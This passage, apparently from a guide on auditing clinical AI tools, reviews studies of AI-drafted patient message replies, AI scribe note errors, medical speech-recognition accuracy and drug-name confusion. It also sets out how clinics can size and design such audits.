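The gap is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers compared their own institution's systems with a vendor's, and they selected the messages, keeping those that needed clinical judgment and leaving out routine requests, longer exchanges, and questions that depended on attachments. Mayo's systems also had looser prompts and access to a specialist radiation oncology database, so nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to the LLMs. A hospital that switched to the same models without building the same search of its records might gain much less.

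Cao and colleagues did not count errors systematically, and they state that the study did not establish safety. The clinicians' comments show why high scores are not enough to establish it. One draft from Gemini, the system with the highest average score, mentioned a medicine that was not in the patient's chart. Another wrongly told a patient to fast before a PSA test, a blood test used to check for prostate cancer.

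### Common faults

The most dangerous error is missed urgency. In the Boston study, most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was or didn't make the urgency clear to the patient. Wrong medical facts were less often the cause, so an LLM's score on a medical exam is a poor guide to this risk. *Generative artificial intelligence responses to patient messages in the electronic health record* (Baxter, Longhurst and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case from a test of GPT-3.5 on 50 angry or distressed messages at UC San Diego. A patient wrote of feeling awful nearly every day and struggling with basic functions. The draft suggested scheduling an appointment, but the patient was in hospital soon after sending the message. Other drafts suggested urgency where the clinician, who knew the problem had already been investigated, had reassured the patient.

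LLMs can also repeat outdated guidance. In 2024, the US Preventive Services Task Force began recommending that women start regular mammograms at 40 instead of 50, but LLMs have learned from many years of text that gives 50 as the starting age. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test of LLMs on general medical questions, lists obsolete treatment protocols among the causes of error. Newer models correct only some mistakes. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* put the same 61 questions to ChatGPT in 2024 and 2026. Eight answers had clinically relevant inaccuracies in 2024, and four of those were still misleading in 2026. A clinic can check for outdated guidance by including test questions on topics where its own guidelines have recently changed.

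Some drafts give advice that would suit a different patient because they don't account for details in the record. In one prostate cancer case at Mayo, all three systems recommended repeating the PSA test every six months, which did not suit that patient's situation. Mayo's own systems had access to the record, so access alone does not solve the problem. *LiveMedBench* includes errors in which an LLM fails to use details in the prompt. When reviewers find such an error, they should check whether the fact the draft missed was in the prompt. If it wasn't, the hospital may be able to fix the error by changing what the software fetches; otherwise, it may need a different prompt or model.

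Generic advice is less dangerous but more common. Some of Epic's drafts at Mayo offered acknowledgment and reassurance without answering the patient's question. Cao and colleagues suggest that this vagueness may be deliberate, since it avoids unsupported recommendations. But the clinician then has to write the answer, or the patient doesn't get one if the clinician sends the draft as is. Seegmiller and colleagues found that drafts also tend to lack the questions a clinician would ask.

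Another common fault is recommending a visit by default. San Diego physicians complained that drafts recommended appointments too readily, yet drafts in Boston were less likely than physicians' own replies to tell patients to come in. The studies used different patients and prompts, which may explain the difference, but recommending a visit by default could also produce both results. If a draft suggests seeing a doctor whatever the problem, a patient with a sore elbow may take a morning off work unnecessarily, while a patient with chest pain may book an appointment for next week when a physician would have written "come in today". A test should therefore count both unnecessary and missed visits.

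### Why drafts can score well and still be unsafe

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 23 studies and concluded that AI drafts generally matched clinicians' replies on the quality of information and often exceeded them on empathy. In a study at New York University, for example, 16 primary care physicians rated GPT-4's drafts as good as real replies on information and better on communication style. A more recent review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reports that studies generally found no major harmful errors, though inaccuracies occasionally occurred.

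Hu and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 answered all 20 simple questions about vein disease appropriately and completely, but only 75% of 20 complex ones. In another test, urologists considered 47% of GPT-3.5's replies to 100 patient messages acceptable. Dermatology reviewers rated physicians' replies as more empathetic than GPT-3.5's and preferred them in most cases. Sixteen of the 23 studies took place outside live clinical systems. Guo and colleagues report that nearly all drafts in the live pilots needed edits before sending.

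AI drafts can score well on average even if a few are dangerous. Suppose reviewers rate 100 drafts, giving 98 of them the top score of 5 and giving a 1 to the two that miss a stroke. The drafts would average 4.92, a higher average than clinicians would get if they missed no strokes and all their replies scored 4.5.

Empathy is a particularly poor guide to safety. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports that higher empathy ratings sometimes accompanied less agreement with the scientific consensus and more potential for harm. Reviewers also find empathy easier to judge than correctness. At Mayo, agreement between clinicians was 0.61 for empathy and 0.25 for correctness, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Patients' ratings may not solve this problem. In a Stanford study that Hu and colleagues include, the replies that satisfied laypeople most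 were not necessarily those that clinicians rated best for information.

There is fairly good evidence that AI drafts can match clinicians on routine questions. To find out whether the drafts are safe, a clinic has to test enough of them to find and count harmful ones.

### How many drafts to test

Suppose a clinic tests 300 drafts from randomly chosen messages and finds none that could seriously harm a patient. The true rate may still be about 1%. If exactly 1% of drafts were harmful, each draft would have a 99% chance of being harmless, and the chance of drawing 300 harmless drafts in a row would be

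0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A clean result would therefore happen about one time in twenty even at a rate of 1%. Statisticians usually treat anything less likely than that as implausible, so 1% is the highest rate that still fits the result. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut, the rule of three, which sets the upper limit at 3/*n* after no events in *n* cases. Here that is 3/300, or 1%. If a clinic wants 99% confidence instead of 95%, the more flexible formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a limit of about 1.5%.

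If 1% of drafts were harmful, a health system whose tool writes 2,000 drafts a week would get 20 harmful ones a week, and its clinicians would have to catch them all. To lower the upper limit on the harmful rate to 0.1%, the health system would need to test 3,000 drafts and find no harmful ones. If it tested only 51 messages, the number in the Mayo comparison, and found no harmful drafts, the upper limit would be about 6%.

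The limit for urgent messages is much higher if the clinic samples only at random, because at the rate of 3 in 70, a sample of 300 contains only about 13 urgent messages. The table shows the highest rates of harmful drafts that are still plausible after a test finds none.

| Sample of 300 | Urgent messages | Limit for urgent messages | Limit for other messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chosen at random | 13 | 21% | 1% |
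| Half chosen for urgency | 150 | 2% | 2% |

The clinic could find no harmful drafts in the random sample even if a fifth of its drafts to urgent patients were harmful. It would learn far more about urgent messages from the second sample, but would have to weight the results to estimate the overall rate. If reviewers found six harmful drafts among the 150 urgent messages (4%) and none among the others, 2% of the sample would be harmful. But only about 4.3% of real messages are urgent, so the best estimate for all drafts would be 4% of 4.3%, or 0.17%. At 2,000 drafts a week, that means three or four harmful drafts, all to patients who need care quickly.

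These limits assume that reviewers recognise every harmful draft. If they notice only half, the true rate could be as high as about 2% even when they find no harmful drafts among 300. Having a second reviewer check each draft makes a miss less likely, but the sample size is still 300, even though there are 600 ratings.

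## Auditing AI-written visit notes for errors

Reviewers can judge a visit note more reliably than a draft reply because they can compare what the AI scribe wrote with what the doctor and patient said. For a draft reply, they have to decide what a good answer would contain.

### Comparing a note with the recording

The clinic needs the recording of the visit and the scribe's draft from before the doctor edited it. The scribe's transcript is a poor substitute for the recording, because if the software misheard something, the transcript and the note will contain the same error.

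To find omissions, auditors check whether the facts in the recording appear in the note. Listing the facts the note should contain before reading it helps, because omissions can be hard to notice in a fluent note. For *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) had two clinical experts make such a list for each of 14 simulated visits, then scored the notes against the lists. To find hallucinations and wrong details, auditors look for the words in the recording that support each statement in the note. They also check that each fact is in the right section.

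Auditors then grade how much each error matters. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses three grades: a critical error could plausibly change treatment or affect safety, a supporting error makes the record worse without changing what happens next, and a peripheral error has no plausible consequence.

Suppose the patient whose new blood pressure tablet makes her dizzy sees her doctor. An audit of the scribe's draft might find these errors (the example is invented).

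| Recording | Draft note | Error | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| She says penicillin gave her a rash | No allergy listed | Omission | Critical |
| The doctor asks reception to book a heart tracing (ECG) | "ECG performed today" | Wrong detail | Critical |
| Nobody mentions sleep | "Dizziness disturbs her sleep" | Hallucination | Supporting |
| Her father had a stroke | Listed under social history | Misplaced fact | Supporting |

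Auditors should agree beforehand how to treat a fact that appears only in the wrong place, because the choice affects the totals. If the note mentioned the penicillin rash in the history but left the allergy list empty, one auditor might count an omission and another might not. A doctor who checks only the allergy list before prescribing would still miss the rash. Fox and colleagues looked at 40 possible omissions that their reviewers had rejected and found that ten were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

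To check for examination findings that the doctor did not say aloud, the clinic has to ask the doctor, preferably on the same day.

### The "One note in three" audit

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues published an audit of three commercial AI scribes. Lead author Sebastian Fox is a physician at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so he has a commercial interest in showing that scribes need evaluation. The audit did not use Composo's products, and the team released its prompts and every error it verified, so others can repeat the method. But it withheld the notes and the names of the scribes, so outsiders cannot check the figures for each product.

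The team ran 142 consultations through the scribes. Of these, 57 were recordings of British primary care clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and 40 were scenarios the team wrote. No real patients took part. The scribes produced 565 notes, about half of them from one product that wrote two notes per consultation.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then read every note against its transcript 12 times. In 11 readings it looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. It listed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, checked each one with instructions to reject it if they could reasonably defend the note. A third model settled disagreements.

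Only 618 possible errors remained, and many were the same mistake found in several readings. Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 represent about 265 distinct errors. At least one verified error appeared in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%).

In 30 of its own scenarios, the team had planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Those scenarios do not seem to have inflated the result, because their notes had a lower error rate (18.3%) than the notes from the British recordings (43.4%).

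Two clinicians checked samples of the verified errors. Fox confirmed 20 of 21, and a clinician not otherwise involved in the study confirmed 12 of 12. Both samples were small, but they suggest that few of the 618 errors are likely to be false alarms.

The three products had errors in 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3% of their notes. These rates don't allow a fair ranking because the product with the lowest rate was given a written transcript, so it could not make speech recognition errors, while the other two worked from audio.

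### Where the errors were

Six groups account for 375 of the 618 verified errors.

| Error | Verified errors | Consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines missing or wrong | 111 | 33 |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 |
| Doctor's stated diagnosis missing | 53 | 22 |
| Vague timing turned into an exact date | 44 | 17 |
| Physical examination written up from a consultation without one | 42 | 10 |
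| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 |

Errors about allergies and medicines were the largest group and among the most dangerous. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the note listed an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is an early treatment for a heart attack, so a doctor who trusted that note might withhold it. In another consultation, the doctor told the patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose. Some notes listed the wrong drug, perhaps because the software transcribed the name incorrectly.

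The scribe similarly invented identity details that were missing from the audio. When one patient's name was inaudible, the scribe called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Another patient gave his name as John Smith, but the note described a 32-year-old woman. In a hospital, the EHR would normally supply the name and sex, and the scribe would know the date of the visit. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls from 31.3% to 24.8%. This adjustment is rough because a scribe with access to the record might also avoid other errors or copy new ones from it.

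The invented examinations are harder to excuse, because a doctor can't listen to a chest or press on an abdomen over the telephone. Two of the three products still wrote up examination findings from telephone consultations. In one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. This made the patient's own report look like a doctor's observation, so the next doctor might not check the rash.

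The scribes could also miss a change of mind. When one doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately corrected this to a wrist brace, two products recorded the thumb splint. Searching the transcript for "thumb" would appear to confirm the note, so auditors have to read to the end of the exchange.

### Why published error rates disagree

The 31.3% figure depends heavily on what the researchers told the reviewers to count. To measure this, Fox and colleagues took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again. They changed only the instruction and kept the model, evidence and settings the same.

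The strict instruction was to reject a possible error if the note was at all defensible or if in doubt. The lenient instruction was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. Claude verified 9.3% of possible errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors verified | Notes with at least one |
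|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient reviewer verified every error that the strict panel did, plus 889 more. The two standards therefore differ mainly in how serious and clear-cut an error has to be. The clearest example is text in the wrong section, where the strict panel verified 4.3% of cases and the lenient reviewer verified 88.5%. A father's stroke listed under social history, for instance, is easy to fault as misplaced but hard to call false.

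Neither standard gives the true rate, but the strict one probably misses errors that matter. Fox and the outside clinician also judged 13 possible errors that the strict panel had rated important but rejected. They did not know which items these were. They considered all 13 genuine and graded 11 critical. They may have been inclined to agree with any error they were shown, since between them they rejected only one of 46 items.

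The standard also affects which kind of error looks most common. Omissions made up 23.1% of the verified errors in this audit, but between 54% and 86% in earlier audits with human reviewers. Strict reviewers can easily confirm a fabrication about sleep if nobody mentioned sleep, but they may disagree about whether leaving out the patient's holiday plans was an error. The panel verified 24.6% of possible fabrications but 6.1% of the 1,284 cases from the search for omissions. If it had verified both at the same 24.6% rate, the search for omissions would have produced about 316 verified errors instead of 78. AI reviewers are also poor at noticing omissions, so the low share is weak evidence that scribes rarely leave things out.

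Error rates in vendor studies also depend on how notes are reviewed and what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor study in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. In another, the share of notes with a flagged error fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the researchers stopped counting clinically reasonable inferences as errors.

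Rates can also differ because they count different things. Researchers linked to one vendor found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in AI notes, which sounds far better than 31.3% of notes. But if a note has 30 sentences and each has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the chance that the note has at least one is

1 − 0.9853³⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36%. The real figure would be lower if hallucinations tend to occur together in the same notes, but a rate per sentence will always look smaller than a rate per note.

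### Comparing two vendors' rates

When Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 reviewed the same 115 notes under the same instruction, Claude flagged errors in about 28% of them and GPT-5.5 in about 55%. If one vendor tells a hospital that 28% of its notes contain an error and another reports 55%, the whole gap could come from the choice of reviewer rather than from the quality of their notes.

If the vendors also used different instructions, the worse product could look better. In the next example, vendor X uses the strict instruction and vendor Y the lenient one. The numbers of possible errors are invented, but the shares of them verified come from the audit.

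| Errors per 100 notes | Vendor X | Vendor Y |
|---|---|---|
| Possible errors | 300 | 200 |
| Errors the vendor reports | 28 (strict) | 158 (lenient) |
| If both used the strict instruction | 28 | 19 |
| If both used the lenient instruction | 237 | 158 |

Vendor Y's notes contain a third fewer errors than vendor X's, but vendor Y reports more than five times as many. It looks worse only because it counted errors more broadly, and perhaps more honestly.

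The example assumes that a reviewer verifies the same share of possible errors for every product, which was not true in the audit. Under the strict standard, the highest share was 4.5 times the lowest. Under the lenient standard, it was 1.2 times the lowest, and two of the products changed places. A hospital comparing two products should therefore audit both on the same visits with the same reviewers, once strictly and once leniently. If the order changes, the audit has not shown which product is better, and the hospital might do better to choose based on price or the kinds of error it most wants to avoid.

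An audit also needs enough notes. With 115 notes, the plausible range for the error rate ran from 20.5% to 36.6%, too wide to distinguish two products whose error rates differ by ten points. By the usual formula, a hospital would need about 350 notes from each product to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 40%. Testing both products on the same visits could reduce that number.

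Running the AI models cost Fox and colleagues about $530 for 565 notes, or less than a dollar a note. Playing the recordings to the scribes takes longer because it happens in real time, and clinicians still have to check a sample. For real visits, the hospital would also need privacy agreements with the AI companies before sending them full transcripts.

A hospital that can't run its own audit can at least ask each vendor who reviewed the notes, what instructions they were given, and what they counted as an error. One vendor advertised that its notes captured 90.2% of relevant information, but it counted missing information as a defect only if the omission was major or critical. NHS England requires health organisations to obtain a supplier's rate of errors and omissions before adopting an AI scribe. Without an agreed way to measure that rate, organisations can meet the requirement with figures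 they can't compare across suppliers.

### Errors that doctors found

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro et al., 2025) describes an earlier test at MedStar Health, a health system in the Washington area. Researchers turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher read the patient's part and a medical resident read the doctor's, while one of two commercial AI scribes drafted a note from the conversation. The residents then reviewed the 44 drafts and found 127 errors in 31 of them (70%).

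The two products made nearly the same number of errors, 66 and 61, but of different kinds. Omissions made up 83% of the first product's errors and 54% of the second's, while the second had more irrelevant or misplaced text (15 errors against 4). The second product's notes might annoy doctors more, but doctors can see surplus text on the page. Biro and colleagues point out that to notice an omission, a doctor has to remember the conversation, which becomes harder after seeing several more patients.

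The test may have been too easy for the scribes, because a senior physician had tidied the scripts and the readers spoke in turn. But the residents had just read the words aloud, so they probably noticed omissions that a doctor at the end of a clinic would miss.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in real visits at UC Davis Health in California. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe and rated 356 of the drafts. For each error, they rated the risk of harm if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

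| Error | Notes | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

An accidental inclusion was something people did discuss but the scribe got wrong or attributed to the wrong person. For example, one note listed the patient as taking an anxiety medicine that the patient's spouse was actually taking.

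Most of the errors (119 of 142) were rated from 1 to 3. Omissions were the most common type, but physicians considered 22% of hallucinations serious, compared with 11% of omissions. These percentages are based on only 16 errors. Nineteen notes (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

If that rate held for all 7,545 notes, about 400 would have contained a potentially serious error. Each physician would have had to find roughly 13 of these among more than 200 notes in two months. In the 960 notes with data on editing, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. Taylor and colleagues did not match edits to errors, so the unedited notes may have needed no correction.

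The physicians rated the notes from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and without a recording. They would not have counted an omission if they had also forgotten the missing detail, so the true rate of omissions is probably above 18%. The physicians had also volunteered for the pilot, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes the project team had asked for.

Thirty-two percent of the notes had an error rated at least 1, close to the 31.3% in Fox's audit. The similar rates don't mean that the two studies confirm each other, because their methods differed. The Davis physicians counted minor errors but relied on memory to find them. Fox's reviewers had the transcript and rejected most of the possible errors they saw.

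The Davis method has the advantage of speed, as the survey took a median of 38 seconds per note. A clinic could ask all its doctors to rate a few notes this way and compare a smaller sample with the recordings to estimate how much the doctors miss.

### AI notes compared with notes by people

Fox and colleagues found errors in a third of the AI-written notes they audited, but doctors' own notes also contain many errors. Because they did not audit any notes written by people, their study cannot show whether an AI scribe would make a hospital's records better or worse.

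The US Veterans Health Administration compared notes that 11 AI scribes and 18 physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers wrote from recordings of five simulated primary care visits, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters, who did not know who or what had written each note, scored ten aspects of quality, such as accuracy and organisation, for a maximum of 50 points. The human-written notes scored higher for all five visits. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* gives the scores for the three visits where the difference was too large to put down to chance.

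| Visit | People | AI scribes |
|---|---|---|
| Back pain, with background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 |
| Chest pain, with both speakers in masks | 42.2 | 34.8 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse care manager | 38.4 | 32.8 |

The other two visits, both with accented speech, showed smaller gaps that could be due to chance. For the back pain visit, the scribes averaged about 2 out of 5 on each aspect, while people who heard the same noisy recording averaged more than 4. This was the only noisy visit, so something else about it may have caused part of the gap. Even so, a clinic should include rooms with thin walls or near a busy corridor in its audit. Across all five visits, the scribes fell furthest behind on thoroughness, by 1.23 points out of 5, according to HealthDay (2026).

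The comparison probably favours people somewhat, because they were writing for a test with no patients waiting and may have taken more care than usual. The scribes' notes were also unedited drafts. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner that no research had yet examined the edited notes that go into patients' charts. The rating scale is another weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency notes in which two raters' scores were almost unrelated when they used the scale's original version, though averaging several raters, as the Veterans study did, reduces this problem.

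Other comparisons have found little difference, or a small advantage for AI. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 18 AI notes scored an average of 37.1 out of 40, compared with 34.6 for clinicians' notes for the same appointments. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison across 710 emergency visits in which AI notes were about as good as human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children.

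Studies comparing doctors' notes with recordings of visits have found large discrepancies. In *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) recorded 49 visits with 11 clinicians at Veterans clinics that used no scribes. Only 31% of the notes covered the medical issues that patients had raised, and nearly half contained information missing from the transcript. They also describe an earlier study in which actors with hidden recorders visited doctors. Across 105 visits, the doctors left out 455 findings and recorded 181 false ones, or about 4.3 and 1.7 per visit.

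The residents in the MedStar test found about 2 omissions and 0.5 additions or wrong details per AI note. These rates are lower than those for doctors' notes, but the two studies used different visits and standards, so comparing scribes with doctors this way is no more reliable than comparing two vendors' rates.

Doctors also record examinations they have not done. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers followed nine emergency medicine residents through 180 visits. The residents knew they were being watched, but not that the study was about the accuracy of their notes. The observers could confirm only 53.2% of the body systems that the notes listed as examined. One likely reason is that EHRs can fill in normal examination findings automatically, and American payment rules had long rewarded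 longer notes.

These false entries were mostly about parts of the body that had little to do with the visit. Among patients with abdominal or urinary problems, observers could not confirm the abdominal or genital examination in 3 of 55 cases, compared with 27 of 33 for the ear, nose and throat examination. An invented ear examination seldom affects the treatment of stomach pain. But a scribe that writes a note from a telephone call about a rash may invent the examination that matters, so hospitals should compare the severity of errors as well as their number.

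The closest to a like-for-like count of invented content comes from a vendor, Suki. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared notes by Suki's AI scribe with notes that physicians wrote from recordings of the same 97 visits. Reviewers gave the two sets similar scores for overall quality but reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. A vendor has little reason to exaggerate its own product's hallucinations, so the direction of the difference is fairly credible. The physicians' 20% may partly reflect strict reviewers, so a hospital's own audit should include some notes that its doctors wrote themselves, and the same reviewers should check both kinds without being told which are which.

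## Checking medical terms, drug names and plain language

An AI draft can get nearly every word right and still name the wrong drug. Many medical terms are easy to confuse because they differ by only a syllable, such as "hypotension" (low blood pressure) and "hypertension" (high blood pressure). *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) reports that medical terms made up only 2.7% of the doctors' words in 57 mock primary care consultations. A clinic that measures accuracy across all words therefore learns little about errors in medical terms, which can do the most harm.

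### Why a low error rate can hide a dangerous mistake

Developers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate: the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose the patient whose new blood pressure tablet makes her dizzy tells her doctor (the example is invented):

"I have been taking hydralazine 50 mg twice a day since Monday and have felt dizzy but no chest pain."

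That is 20 words, counting "50" and "mg" as one word each. Hydralazine lowers blood pressure, while the similar-sounding hydroxyzine is an antihistamine for itching and anxiety. Each transcript below contains one error.

| Error in the transcript | Word error rate | Error rate for medical terms |
|---|---|---|
| "and felt dizzy" for "and have felt dizzy" | 1/20 = 5% | 0/3 = 0% |
| "hydroxyzine" for "hydralazine" | 1/20 = 5% | 1/3 = 33% |
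| "15 mg" for "50 mg" | 1/20 = 5% | 0/3 = 0% |
| "but chest pain" for "but no chest pain" | 1/20 = 5% | 0/3 = 0% |

All four transcripts are 95% correct, but only the first is harmless. The second names hydroxyzine, which the patient doesn't take. Because hydroxyzine can also cause dizziness, nothing in the note would look odd. Her doctor might tell her to stop hydroxyzine and leave her on the tablet that is causing the dizziness.

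The last column counts only errors in medical terms, here "hydralazine", "dizzy" and "chest pain". Behling's free scoring tool does this with a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. It treats a multi-word name as one term, so "insulin lispro" (fast-acting) in place of "insulin glargine" (long-acting) counts as fully wrong instead of half right. But the list leaves out plain numbers and words such as "no", so the wrong dose and the false chest pain both score 0%. The list also leaves out most laboratory tests. A clinic has to check for all these errors separately.

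Clinicians' judgments confirm that the word error rate is a poor guide to harm. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) had two clinicians compare 298 patient remarks with faulty transcripts of them and judge whether each error would change their understanding of the patient's condition. The clinicians most often answered no, and their ratings correlated poorly with the word error rate. The researchers then tuned a prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro to make the same judgment, and the model matched the clinicians' agreed rating in 90% of test cases. A clinic could use such a tool to screen many transcripts, but the test had only 50 cases, and several of the researchers work for Ufonia, whose AI calls patients after cataract surgery.

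Noise can add dangerous errors while barely changing the word error rate. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added noise to recordings of 272 simulated consultations and had the same LLM write up each one with and without the noise. Mild, steady noise raised the word error rate by only 0.7 percentage points, but the share of write-ups with a high-risk error rose from 13.6% to 27.2%. Another LLM graded the write-ups against facts that physicians had checked, so the increase is more credible than the exact percentages.

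### How well software recognises medical speech

Speech recognition accuracy depends heavily on whether a doctor is dictating or talking with a patient. Google trained MedASR, a small, free speech-recognition model, on about 4,500 hours of recordings, mostly of physicians dictating. Wu, Variani and colleagues (2026) report in *MedASR* that its word error rate on internal medicine dictation was 8.7%, compared with 21.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44.5% for the largest version of Whisper, OpenAI's free speech-recognition model. MedASR probably had an advantage because the test recordings came from the same collection as its training data, though from different speakers. On a public set of recordings, the rates were much closer, at 5.2% for MedASR, 5.9% for Gemini and 12.5% for Whisper.

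Behling tested MedASR and a small version of Whisper on short recordings full of medical terms and on the mock consultations.

| Recordings | Model | Error rate, all words | Error rate, medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with many medical terms | Whisper | 23.0% | 30.8% |
| Short, with many medical terms | MedASR | 17.9% | 18.6% |
| Mock consultations | Whisper | 19.1% | 23.4% |
| Mock consultations | MedASR | 42.8% | 24.5% |

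In conversation, MedASR's word error rate was more than twice Whisper's, but the two did about equally well on medical terms. Neither result was predictable from Google's dictation figures. Both models are small and ran on basic settings, so a commercial scribe may do much better. *Benchmarking von ASR-Modellen im deutschen medizinischen Kontext* (Schuster, Trögele and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models on simulated German conversations between doctors and patients. The best models had word error rates below 3% in some cases, but others did far worse, especially on medical terms and dialect. A clinic should ask its vendor for the error rate on medical terms in conversation, broken down by accent.

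### Similar drug names

Software can correct some mix-ups by comparing the transcript with a database of medical terms that sound alike. In *MedSpeak* (2026), this method and further training of the LLM cut the word error rate on spoken medical questions from 7.7% to 3.0%. In a harder test of easily confused terms, reported in *MedAstra* (2026), uncorrected transcripts had 71.6% of the terms right. MedSpeak's correction raised this to 82.4% and a newer method to 89.6%, leaving about one term in ten wrong.

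In typed messages, LLMs can also confuse drugs with similar names. Many drug names have an ending that indicates their class, such as "-cillin" for penicillin antibiotics. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten LLMs on invented names with real endings, such as "dimicillin". The models tended to treat these as real drugs of the matching class, and in a multiple-choice test the larger models did so more often.

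Guessing a drug's class from its name can also produce errors about real drugs. Olmo 3 7B, a small model, described antazoline, an antihistamine, as working like naphazoline, a decongestant. Ai2, the research institute that develops Olmo, reports in *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) that the model showed little sign of specific knowledge about 51–59% of the drugs tested. For another 12–18%, it seemed to rely mainly on the name's ending. Larger models probably know more about real drugs, but a bad transcript can still mislead them. If the speech software writes a nonexistent drug name ending in "-cillin", the LLM may produce a confident note about an antibiotic.

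To test a scribe for such errors, a clinic can list the sound-alike drugs its doctors prescribe and have staff read aloud sentences containing them in an ordinary consulting room. In daily use, software can compare every drug in a draft with a drug dictionary and the patient's medication list. The dictionary would catch "dimicillin" but not "hydroxyzine", which is a real drug. The medication list would catch both if it is up to date.

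### Brand and generic names

Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, the painkiller also known as paracetamol. If a patient writes that she takes Tylenol four times a day and the draft suggests adding acetaminophen, she could take a dangerous double dose.

In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) changed only the drug names in questions from two medical exams, replacing generic names with brand names. LLMs' accuracy fell by about 4% on average. Llama 3 70B, one of the larger models, dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%. When asked directly, the larger models matched brand names to generic names correctly more than 97% of the time, but they did not always make the same match when answering the exam questions. The models may have partly memorised the questions, which mostly used generic names. A public collection of training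 text overlapped with 99% of the test questions from one of the exams.

Those models are now several generations old, but a clinic can run the same test on its current tool by swapping brand and generic drug names in old messages and checking whether the advice in the drafts changes. It should generate several drafts for each version, since some tools produce different drafts even when the message is the same.

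LLMs also use different drug names for different readers. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice, found that answers mentioning the antidepressant sertraline included the brand name Zoloft 35.3% of the time when written for patients and 16.5% when written for clinicians, nearly always beside the generic name. But for lisdexamfetamine, a medicine for ADHD, a third of the answers for patients gave only the brand name, Vyvanse. A patient whose bottle says "lisdexamfetamine" might not realise the reply is about her medicine. The clinic can reduce this risk by instructing the LLM to give both names.

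### Abbreviations, negation and doses

The same abbreviation can mean different things in different notes. "RA" can stand for rheumatoid arthritis or room air, so "oxygen 97% on RA" usually means the patient was breathing without extra oxygen. An LLM that misreads it could write a reply about arthritis the patient doesn't have. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulfate. A clinic can collect the ambiguous abbreviations in its own notes, put each into test records with different meanings, and count how often the LLM's drafts use the wrong meaning. If the record doesn't make the meaning clear, the LLM should leave the abbreviation for the clinician to resolve.

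Negation errors are common. In one simulated consultation that Jiang and colleagues used, the patient said "I don't see that larger circular rash", and the transcript left out "don't". Such a rash can be a sign of Lyme disease, so the error could lead to unnecessary treatment. Even without added noise, 19.1% of the consultations had at least one clinically relevant negation error. With loud, steady noise, the share rose to 39.7%.

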